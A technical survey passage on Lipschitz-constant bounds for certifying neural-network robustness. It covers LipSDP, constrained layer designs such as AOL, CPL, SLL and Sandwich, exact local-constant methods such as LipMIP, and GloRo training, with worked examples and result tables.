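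The second of these figures is not strictly a proven bound. Wang and colleagues could not compute the matrix's largest eigenvalue exactly, so they estimated it with the Lanczos algorithm, which approaches the true value from below. An underestimate makes the penalty too small, and the large factor p magnifies the error. General-purpose solvers can also return invalid bounds. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers, SCS returned 7.38 and the more precise MOSEK returned 7.43. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the lower figure was valid.

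Even if the AlexNet figure is correct, it is far too large for certification. If it held for the whole network and for all the class scores together, an image would need a margin of about 10,500 to be certified at radius 36/255, and a margin of 20 would give a radius below 0.0003.

### Training with random subspaces

Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, include Lipschitz conditions in training. For small networks, they rewrite LipSDP's matrix condition so that it is convex in a transformed set of weights and multipliers. On MNIST, this gave a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for normal training.

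For larger networks, Abdeen and colleagues propose RS-LMI, which assumes only that the activations are 1-Lipschitz. The condition then splits into one per layer, and the bound is the product of the spectral norms, which is looser than LipSDP's bound. To save time, RS-LMI checks each layer's condition only in a random subspace of its inputs. Abdeen and colleagues say that the bound then holds with high probability, but a subspace can easily miss a direction in which a layer stretches vectors strongly. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, and the layer stretches a single direction tenfold and sends all the others to zero, then the layer typically stretches vectors in the subspace by a factor of at most about 1. A safe certificate would require the spectral norms of the trained weights.

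RS-LMI reached a bound of 13.58 on CIFAR-10 with 83% accuracy in 18 minutes. LipDiff's bound of 14.82 is for a network with different weights, so the two figures are little evidence of which method bounds a given network more tightly. On ImageNet, an 18-layer residual network had a bound of 65,464 and 63% accuracy. Abdeen and colleagues compare this with a product bound of 195,633, but that number equals 67.77 × 2,886.73, the product bound for the two parts of AlexNet. The reported improvement therefore seems to come from comparing two different architectures.

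### A smaller constant may certify few additional images

On a fixed network, halving the bound L doubles every certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius rises only if some correctly classified images have margins that were too small for the old bound but are large enough for the new one. If we assume for simplicity that the table's bounds for the MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons hold for each of its ten scores, an input change of size r can reduce the margin by at most 2Lr. To be certified at radius 0.3, an image then needs a margin above 5.6 with the product bound and above 2.9 with LipSDP. At radius 1.58, the thresholds are 29.4 and 15.2. Even if the true constant were as low as the steepest sampled gradient, the threshold at that radius would be 5.0.

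LipSDP can also bound the difference between two class scores by replacing the last weight matrix with the difference between the two corresponding rows. This bound is at least as tight as √2 times the LipSDP bound on the Lipschitz constant of the full score vector. But each pair of classes requires its own semidefinite program, so there are 45 programs for ten classes and 499,500 for 1,000 classes.

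On harder datasets, even the exact Lipschitz constant may be too large to give useful certificates. At the image Brau and colleagues examined, the margin of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz constant for the margin is at least 146. With a constant that large, an image would need a margin above 20 to be certified at radius 36/255, about twice the margin of this image. A global constant depends on the steepest point in the input space, so a single steep region reduces the certified radius of every image. No method can certify this image at 36/255, because a successful attack exists within half that distance.

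Tighter bounds help more on MNIST. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' normally trained network, the exact constant would have raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to at most about 0.5, half of what they reached by training for larger margins. After that training, the product bound was tight enough that the exact constant could have increased the radii by at most 42%. LipSDP can therefore improve certified radii most on networks that were not trained for margins, although the resulting radii may still be small. It cannot improve the bound for an orthogonal network whose product bound is already exact, and its original form does not cover MaxMin, which acts on pairs of numbers.

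Comparing the constants of different networks is even less informative. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest using LipSDP to select the most robust model from a group, and they found lower bounds after two kinds of robust training. But a lower constant may reflect only smaller scores. Dividing all the scores of Abdeen and colleagues' normally trained MNIST network by 14.3 would give the bound of 9.8 they achieved by training, without changing any certified radius. They report accuracy and Lipschitz bounds but not the margins needed to tell how much certified accuracy improved. Syed and Hu likewise compare only bounds and running times.

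Control engineering uses the Lipschitz constant more directly, without a margin. If a network controls a machine, a bound on how strongly the network amplifies changes in its input can help prove that the feedback loop is stable. But a single number discards information about how the network and the machine interact. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) retains part of this information in a matrix condition whose size depends on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth. For classifiers, the weights of layers such as SLL and Sandwich satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition by construction.

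## Layers built from the SDP condition against a penalized product bound

LipSDP runs after training, and its running time rises steeply with network size. Its matrix condition can instead be used to design layers. If every setting of a layer's parameters satisfies the condition, the Lipschitz bound holds throughout training and no solver is needed afterwards. The SLL and Sandwich layers are designed this way, and the simpler AOL and CPL layers turn out to satisfy the same kind of condition. Kuang and colleagues propose the more basic method of keeping the ordinary product bound and penalizing it during training until it becomes tight.

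### One inequality behind AOL, CPL and SLL

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, start from any weight matrix W and look for a diagonal matrix T with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Two functions then have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

g(x) = W T^(−1/2) x + b

h(x) = x − 2 W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. For g this follows directly, because the condition on T makes the spectral norm of W T^(−1/2) at most 1.

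For h, suppose the input changes by v, the inputs of the neurons by u = Wᵀv and their outputs by a. The squared length of the change in h is

‖v − 2WT⁻¹a‖² = ‖v‖² − 4 Σ aᵢuᵢ/Tᵢ + 4 ‖WT⁻¹a‖².

The condition on T limits the last term to 4 Σ aᵢ²/Tᵢ, so the total is at most

‖v‖² − 4 Σ aᵢ(uᵢ − aᵢ)/Tᵢ.

The slope inequality that LipSDP uses makes each product aᵢ(uᵢ − aᵢ) nonnegative, so the change in h is never longer than v. MaxMin doesn't satisfy this inequality, so h needs an activation that does, such as ReLU. The linear layer g works with any 1-Lipschitz activation.

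The known layers differ only in form and in the choice of T. In the table, G is the entrywise absolute value of WᵀW.

| Layer | Form | Entry i of T |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the spectral norm | g | ‖W‖² |
| AOL | g | Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ |
| CPL | h | ‖W‖² |
| SLL | h | Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ, with trainable q > 0 |

AOL, the almost-orthogonal layer, comes from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. Their proof needs only the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², which gives

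vᵀWᵀWv ≤ Σ Gᵢⱼ |vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ Σ Gᵢⱼ (vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ) vᵢ².

If a matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both row sums of G are 1.6, so AOL divides both columns by √1.6, and the singular values become 1 and 0.5. With perpendicular columns of length 1, both singular values would have stayed at 1. Overlapping columns therefore shrink the layer's output, which makes large margins harder to reach, and training moves towards nearly orthogonal matrices even though no constraint requires them. For a convolution, the computation needed to find the scaling factors depends on the kernel size, not the image size.

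*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) introduced the convex potential layer (CPL). The layer takes one gradient descent step on a convex function whose gradient is Wσ(Wᵀx + b). In one dimension, the slope of this gradient lies between 0 and ‖W‖², so a step of size 2/‖W‖² gives a function with slopes between −1 and 1, while a longer step could increase the distance between two points.

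With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, CPL computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. A ReLU layer can thus have a slope of size 1 almost everywhere without being linear. Anil and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns plain chains of matrices and activations, and CPL adds its input back to the result. With more neurons, though, CPL can shrink the distance between inputs. If all the neurons are active, the layer multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², which is zero when s = ‖W‖/√2. Meunier and colleagues suspected that this slack reduces their networks' certified accuracy somewhat. They estimate the spectral norm of W, which CPL also needs, with one step of power iteration per training step and 100 steps before evaluation. An estimate that is too low would make the layer's step too long.

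SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, avoids computing the spectral norm by combining CPL's form with a generalization of AOL's row sums. The only change to the proof is that 2|vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ (qⱼ/qᵢ)vᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)vⱼ² replaces the unweighted inequality. The numbers q let training reduce one neuron's entry in T while increasing another's.

The first SLL code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this small change broke the Lipschitz guarantee. For example, a single neuron with weight 1 and q = 10⁻⁶ gets T = ½ instead of 1, so the layer becomes x − 4 ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 3. After Kai Hu reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in October 2023. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for the largest network fell from 51.3% to 47.1%. Hu, Leino and colleagues list higher SLL figures at this radius that match the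 uncorrected results, so those figures aren't valid certified accuracies.

Certifying an SLL network still takes as little computation as certifying an orthogonal network. On four GPUs, certifying the largest SLL network on the whole Tiny-ImageNet validation set took 8 seconds, while a competing method that computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image took 41 minutes.

### Sandwich layers

AOL, CPL and SLL each satisfy a condition for one layer at a time, so the product of their bounds can still be loose. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, start from LipSDP's condition for the whole network. Their Sandwich layer places the activation between two matrices:

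h(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive trainable scales. A version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices produces A and B from unconstrained parameters. This requires one matrix inversion per layer, or one per frequency for a convolution.

The proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz is short. Let v be the change in the input, a the change in the activation's output, and p = Ψa. Multiplying each neuron's slope inequality by its squared scale and adding them up gives ‖p‖² ≤ √2 pᵀBv. The squared length of the output change is 2‖Aᵀp‖². With AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ and w = √2 Bᵀp,

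2‖Aᵀp‖² = 2‖p‖² − ‖w‖² ≤ 2wᵀv − ‖w‖² = ‖v‖² − ‖v − w‖² ≤ ‖v‖².

The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), again shows the benefit. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm halves this function, but a Sandwich layer can keep the original weights. Let B be the column (1, −1)/√2, let both rows of A be (1/√2, 0), and let Ψ be the identity. Then AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, and the layer outputs (|x|, 0) with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 1.

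A Sandwich network applies two matrices between consecutive activations, the outer matrix of one layer and the inner matrix of the next. Their product is a single weight matrix, so the trained model is an ordinary feedforward network. Wang and Manchester proved that these networks are exactly those that satisfy LipSDP's condition for the chosen bound. The spectral norms of the merged matrices can exceed 1.

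The test of tightness was to fit a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1, using networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. A good fit needs the steepest slope the limit allows. The table gives the steepest slope found in each trained network, as a percentage of the limit.

| Limit | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
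| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

In the Sandwich network with a Lipschitz limit of 1, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9. But the comparison puts orthogonal layers at a disadvantage, because Wang and Manchester used ReLU as their default activation instead of MaxMin. On images, Sandwich's tighter bound has not helped it outperform the best orthogonal networks. BRONet, for example, certifies more Tiny-ImageNet images at radius 36/255, though with about twice as many parameters.

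*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) keeps the singular values of a matrix W below γ by replacing W with γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2), which changes each singular value s to γs/√(α + s²). *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound to learn Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable.

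### Four causes of a loose product bound

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product bound is far too loose for an arbitrary network. They attribute this to dead neurons, biases, neuron scaling and ill-conditioned weights, and argue that a suitable architecture and training objective can remove all four causes.

The product bound includes the full weights of dead neurons, even though these neurons don't affect the function. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its product bound is 10⁶. Adding each layer's input to its output lets the signal pass through even when neurons are dead, but the usual bound for such a layer is 1 + ‖W‖, and the product of these bounds grows exponentially with depth.

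Biases determine which neurons are on together, and therefore which ones cancel. Take an even number d of neurons and the function

−ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ⋯ + ReLU(x + b_d).

Both weight vectors have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If all the biases are equal, the terms cancel and the function is zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with negative output weights are on for x between −1 and 1, and the slope there is −d/2. LipSDP gives the same bound for every choice of biases, so its bound is at least d/2 even when the function is zero. So the possible error of any method that ignores biases grows with the layer's width.

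The scaling of neurons affects the product bound but not the function, so one can search for the scaling with the smallest product. In the network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), multiply the incoming weights by s and t and divide the outgoing weights to match. The squared product bound becomes

(9s² + 4t²)(1/s² + 1/t²) = 13 + 9s²/t² + 4t²/s².

The minimum is 25, at s²/t² = 2/3, so the best rescaling lowers the product bound only from 5.10 to 5, while LipSDP gives 3. Rescaling can never bring the product bound below LipSDP's bound, because LipSDP's bound is the same for every scaling and never exceeds the product bound.

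Training has more freedom than rescaling because it can change the weights themselves. The function

(3 − t) · ReLU(x) − (2 − t) · ReLU(x)

is the same for every t, and with the best scaling its product bound is 5 − 2t for t between 0 and 2. As t rises from 0 to 2, the bound falls from 5 to 1. The second neuron then has weight zero, and the bound is exact. A penalty on the product bound rewards every step along this path, although the network's output never changes.

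Kuang and colleagues tried rescaling on a trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and at least 97% test accuracy. They compared the result with ECLipsE, which approximates LipSDP one layer at a time.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved just over half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. It is also safe to stop early, because every scaling gives a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast, which needs no solver, would be harder to beat on time. Lowering the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 lengthens each certified radius by 22%, a modest gain for certification.

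The last cause is ill-conditioning. The condition number of an invertible matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, so it is 1 exactly when the matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Kuang and colleagues consider a deep network without activations whose square matrices multiply to the identity:

W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ = I.

When square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their spectral norms equals the true Lipschitz constant, 1, if and only if every matrix has condition number 1. For example, diag(2, 1) followed by diag(½, 1) is the identity, but their norms are 2 and 1, so the product bound is 2.

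The matrices before the last one multiply to W_L⁻¹, so the product bound is at least ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_L⁻¹‖, the condition number of W_L. If the product bound is 1, this condition number must also be 1, so W_L is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The same argument applies to the remaining matrices. Conversely, if every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one, the absolute values of the multiples are the norms, and they must multiply to 1.

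In this setting, minimizing the product bound leads to the same matrices that orthogonal layers impose from the start, up to scaling. The theorem does not cover networks with activations, for which Kuang and colleagues rely on experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, they trained MNIST networks with and without the penalty. Without it, the product bound was 187 and the steepest slope a search could find was 59. With it, they were 5.69 and 5.18, so the bound was at most 10% too large. The singular values of each matrix also moved towards the largest one, which is consistent with the theorem. Test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%, and error under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 fell from 13.0% to 4.9%.

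### The cosine–sine activation and the penalty

To deal with dead neurons and biases, Kuang and colleagues replace the ReLU with a pair of functions. Each neuron passes its input z to both cos z and sin z, and a layer followed by the next weight matrix computes

A cos(Wx) + B sin(Wx).

As z changes, the point (cos z, sin z) moves around a circle at speed 1. The pair therefore preserves the length of small changes in z everywhere, and no neuron can go dead, but the next matrix has twice as many columns.

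The layer needs no biases, because

cos(z + b) = cos b · cos z − sin b · sin z,

and a similar formula holds for the sine. Shifting z by b is the same as rotating the pair by a fixed angle, and A and B can absorb the rotation without any change in the norm of the combined matrix (A B). The product bound is ‖(A B)‖ · ‖W‖. For one hidden layer with as many neurons as inputs and an invertible W, the earlier version of the paper proves that this bound is too large by a factor of less than √2 times the condition number of W. No such guarantee exists for ReLU, where biases can make the looseness arbitrarily large.

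The training method keeps the product bound K near a chosen budget L\* by minimizing the ordinary loss plus μK. It starts with μ = 0.0001 and multiplies μ by K/L\* every 200 steps, so the penalty weight grows when K is above the budget and shrinks when K is below it. Unlike Sandwich or CPL, this method does not guarantee the budget at every step, but the certificate can use the value of K computed from the finished network.

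### Ten budgets on MNIST

Kuang and colleagues compared the cosine–sine network with Sandwich, AOL, CPL, SLL and a ReLU network trained with the same penalty. They gave every network a hidden width of 100 and trained it for 200 passes through MNIST at each of ten budgets between 10 and 100. The cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at seven budgets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest (10, 12.9 and 16.7). At a budget of 77.43, the final cosine–sine network exceeded the budget by 0.23%, although the reported loss averages only training steps that met it.

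A lower training loss at the same Lipschitz bound is evidence that a network fits the training data better within that limit, but it is only weak evidence about certified accuracy, which Kuang and colleagues don't compare. Test accuracy was nearly equal across the methods, between 98.05% and 98.79%. Some average losses are as low as 10⁻⁹, so many of the differences in loss arise on images that the networks already classify with great confidence. When the loss on an image is that small, it is roughly proportional to e^(−margin), so a loss a thousand times lower corresponds to a margin only about 6.9 larger. At a Lipschitz bound of 100, this adds 6.9/(√2 · 100) ≈ 0.05 to the certified radius.

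The tight budgets, where CPL performed best, are probably the most relevant to certification. A margin of 10 gives a radius of 0.71 when the bound is 10, but only 0.07 when it is 100, so a network with a tight budget must achieve large radii to reach a low loss.

### Autoencoders

The second comparison uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Kuang and colleagues limited the Lipschitz bound to 1 and varied the width d of the narrow hidden layers. Principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method of compression, is a baseline. "MaxMin" refers to networks with orthogonalized matrices and the MaxMin activation. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on test images, in thousandths.

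| Method | d = 8 | d = 16 | d = 32 | d = 64 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.83 | 9.05 | 4.23 |
| Sandwich | 41.65 | 30.12 | 18.65 | 11.71 | 7.58 |
| AOL | 38.47 | 28.19 | 19.72 | 9.88 | 5.04 |
| CPL | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.84 | 9.06 | 4.21 |
| SLL | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.84 | 9.05 | 4.21 |
| MaxMin | 37.44 | 26.86 | 16.83 | 9.05 | 4.21 |
| ReLU with penalty | 37.44 | 27.88 | 18.63 | 10.34 | 5.89 |
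| Cosine–sine with penalty | 33.05 | 22.23 | 12.99 | 6.90 | 3.36 |

Only the cosine–sine network clearly beats PCA, with errors 12% to 24% lower. CPL, SLL and MaxMin almost exactly match PCA, which suggests that they learned little beyond a linear projection. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, because the ReLU network trained with the same penalty does no better than PCA at any width.

Sandwich has a higher error than the penalized ReLU networks at all five widths. This is surprising because every ReLU network with a product bound of at most 1 also satisfies LipSDP's condition, so a Sandwich network of the same size could represent any of them. The difference must come from training. Kuang and colleagues used one random seed and the same learning rate for every method, and tuning each method separately might change the ranking.

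The Lipschitz bound of 1 for these autoencoders applies to distances measured as ‖U⁻¹x‖, where each network learns the matrix U, which defines its coordinates. In Euclidean distance, the guaranteed bound is larger by a factor of U's condition number, which the method does not limit. Even in the learned coordinates, a search of the cosine–sine networks found steepest slopes between 0.52 and 0.76, while the certified bounds were about 0.98. The search may have missed steeper slopes, but these results do not show a bound as nearly exact as the earlier MNIST classifier's.

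All of these networks are fully connected and small enough that computing exact spectral norms at every step is easy. The closest evidence at larger scale comes from LiResNet, which also trains against its product bound and trails BRONet and LipNeXt on ImageNet. LiResNet does not use the cosine–sine activation, and nobody appears to have tested that activation on colour photographs.

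## Exact and local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks

A local Lipschitz constant measures how steep the network can be within a ball around the image, while the product bound and LipSDP cover all inputs. A solver can find the local constant exactly for small ReLU networks, and faster algorithms can bound it for larger ones.

### LipMIP

Wherever no ReLU is switching between on and off, a ReLU network is linear, and its derivative is

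J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of J among the on/off patterns that occur inside the ball. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis introduce LipMIP, which writes this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

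Every ReLU gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. Suppose interval arithmetic shows that the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then the constraints

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

force a to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The paper's appendix misprints this pair: with l = −3 and u = 1, the printed version would exclude z = −2. The chain rule also multiplies other numbers by a. To set y = a·t for a number t between p and q, the program uses four inequalities:

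t − q(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − p(1 − a) and p·a ≤ y ≤ q·a.

If a = 1, the first two give y = t. If a = 0, the last two give y = 0.

Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x + 2)

for x between −2 and 2. With a and b as the states of its two ReLUs, its slope is 3a − 2b, so the four patterns have slopes 0, 3, −2 and 1. A slope of 3 would need x > 0 for the first ReLU to be on and x < −1 for the second to be off, which is impossible, so LipMIP returns the exact constant, 2. Letting a and b take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program, LipLP, which is much faster to solve but returns 2.33. LipSDP gives 3 and the product bound is 5.10, as for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), which has the same weights.

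LipMIP handles ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. For a single score, the ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the ℓ1 constant is the largest single absolute value. Linear constraints and binary variables can express both, but not the Euclidean length that the ℓ2 constant requires. LipMIP therefore can't compute the ℓ2 constants that most by-construction networks use. Kuang and colleagues list a newer exact method, by Sbihi and colleagues, that allows quadratic constraints.

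The result is exact only if the network is in general position, which roughly means that its ReLUs don't switch at the same place by coincidence. In the earlier example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), both ReLUs switch at x = 0, where the program can treat one as on and the other as off. LipMIP would return 3, a valid bound, although the true constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that randomly chosen weights almost never produce a network that isn't in general position.

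### How loose the other estimates are

Exact values let us measure the error of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and computed constants over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. They also trained networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden ReLUs on artificial data, and computed constants over the whole unit cube. The table gives average times and errors relative to the exact constant.

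| Method | Type of result | MNIST time | MNIST error | Artificial data, time | Artificial data, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 random gradients | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
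| LipSDP | see below | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| Product bound | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

FastLip uses interval arithmetic on the entries of J. The figures for LipSDP are a poor measure of the method. Jordan and Dimakis used LipSDP-Network, the version later shown to be unsound, so its results aren't proven upper bounds. They also had to convert its ℓ2 constants to ℓ∞ by multiplying by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST. The product bound has the same conversion factor.

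CLEVER estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling the gradient at 512,000 random points, fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest gradient norm in each of 500 batches, and extrapolating to the maximum. Sampling can only prove a lower bound on the constant, and certification needs an upper bound, so CLEVER can't certify robustness. If its estimate is 37% too low, the resulting radius is 59% too large.

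An exact method is also useful for studying how training affects the Lipschitz constant. On a small network with two inputs, Jordan and Dimakis found that adversarial training (training on attacked examples) kept the constant lowest, while the common ℓ2 penalty on the weights made it higher than using no penalty.

### Why exact methods do not scale

Only ReLUs that can switch on or off inside the ball add to the number of activation patterns, but 60 of them allow up to about 10¹⁸ patterns. The solver rules out most patterns in groups, but sometimes too many remain to check. Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a factor almost proportional to the network's size is computationally hard.

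LipMIP's running time grows quickly even on small networks. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on three-layer networks with 16 inputs. LipMIP took 16 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer, but with 64 it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Its best bound by then was 102.64, about three times the product bound of 33.02. Stopping LipMIP early always gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may be loose. In Jordan and Dimakis's own tests on small networks, getting within 10% of the exact value took 85% to 98% of the full running time.

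Classifiers with many classes take longer to analyze because every rival class needs its own constant. On networks with 100 classes, Jordan and Dimakis covered all the rival classes with one program, which took 6 seconds instead of 98 but returned an average constant of 350 instead of 72.

Branch and bound can also search the patterns without a general-purpose solver. LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, splits on the state of one ReLU at a time and bounds each case with interval arithmetic. It found the exact constant of the network with 32 neurons per layer in 3 seconds, but after a minute on the network with 64 it had reached only 30.59, because intervals are too loose to rule out many cases. According to Kuang and colleagues, Biertümpfel and colleagues combined an exponential-time search with semidefinite programming in 2026, which reduces some of the looseness caused by LipSDP ignoring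 biases.

### Bounding the Jacobian

FastLip, its successor RecurJac and the method of Shi and colleagues bound J without searching through activation patterns. They first bound every neuron's input over the ball. Only the ReLUs that might switch then have an unknown slope, which lies between 0 and 1. If the ball is too small for any ReLU to switch, J is the same throughout it and the local constant is exact.

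The algorithms then work backwards through the product for J. Let t be the derivative of the score with respect to a neuron's output, and suppose it lies between a negative number p and a positive number q. If the neuron's slope d is unknown, d·t is at least min(t, 0) and at most max(t, 0). RecurJac replaces these limits with the constants p and q. Shi and colleagues use straight lines instead:

p(q − t)/(q − p) ≤ d·t ≤ q(t − p)/(q − p).

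These are provably the tightest possible linear limits. If t ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, then at t = 0 RecurJac bounds d·t between −1.5 and 1.5, while the straight lines bound it between −0.75 and 0.75. The lines also preserve the dependence of d·t on t, so contributions from different neurons can still cancel in later steps.

If time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the result further by branch and bound. They fix one uncertain ReLU as on or off but leave the bounds on the other neurons unchanged, so some cases may correspond to no actual input. For f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x + 2), for example, the method would still include a slope of 3, which no input produces.

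The method extends to convolutional networks that LipMIP and LipBaB can't handle. The table gives ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants averaged over 100 test images and computed without branch and bound.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
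| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The new bounds are 15 to 3,500 times smaller than the product bounds, but they are still too large for certification. With a constant of 18,638, certifying an image against an ℓ∞ change of one brightness step out of 255 would require a margin of about 146. Shi and colleagues could not scale the method to networks with tens of convolutional layers. They also expect its bounds to be much looser for ℓ2 perturbations, because it bounds each neuron separately.

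Semidefinite programming suits local ℓ2 constants better. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) add constraints specific to ReLUs and derive a test that can show the resulting bound is exact. Their programs become too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input.

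Xu and Sivaranjani extended their layer-by-layer method ECLipsE to local constants in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025). Restricting the region narrows the slope limits, as in LipSDP. The most accurate version of the new method solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. A faster version uses fewer variables, and a third replaces the solver with a formula.

### Larger balls

A local constant certifies only changes that stay inside its ball, so a larger certified radius requires a constant for a larger ball. More ReLUs can switch in a larger ball, which makes the bounds looser. For example, both ReLUs in f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x + 2) stay on within a distance of 1 from x = 1, so the local constant is 1. Within a distance of 1.5, the first ReLU can switch off, and the constant rises to 2. Within 2.5, both can switch off, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 3, which is no better than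 LipSDP's global bound, although the true constant is still 2.

Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on their network with 64 neurons per hidden layer.

| ℓ∞ radius | Product bound | LipMIP | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.02 | 15.49 (8 s) | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 33.02 | 15.71 (404 s) | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | 33.02 | 102.64 (unfinished) | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
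| 0.2 | 33.02 | 244.47 (unfinished) | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

The local Lipschitz constant can't shrink as the ball grows, so at radius 0.1 it lies between 15.71 and 16.30. RecurJac's rise to 20.25 therefore comes mostly from a looser bound rather than a steeper network. At radius 0.2, RecurJac is twice as loose as the product bound, and a minute of branch and bound barely improves on the product bound.

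### Training against the global bound

A certifier that uses local bounds has to compute one for every image. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, argued that local bounds are unnecessary if training makes the global bound small enough. Their GloRo networks have ordinary dense and convolutional layers, with no orthogonality constraint, and are trained directly against the product bound.

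A GloRo network has one additional class, which means "not certified". Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i, ε the radius to certify and Kᵢⱼ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of yⱼ − yᵢ. The score of the additional class is

max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + Kᵢⱼ · ε),

the level that the strongest rival could reach, relative to yⱼ, within the ball. If the two highest scores are 5 and 3, ε is 0.3 and K is 4, the additional class scores 4.2, and the prediction is certified. If K is 10, it scores 6 and wins.

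"Not certified" is never the correct label, so the usual classification loss penalizes it like any other wrong answer. The network can lower this loss by increasing the margin or reducing K. Tsuzuku and colleagues had earlier raised the score of every wrong class, but GloRo leaves the original scores unchanged, so it doesn't penalize classes that are too far behind to affect certification. Leino and colleagues got their best results with a loss that has separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

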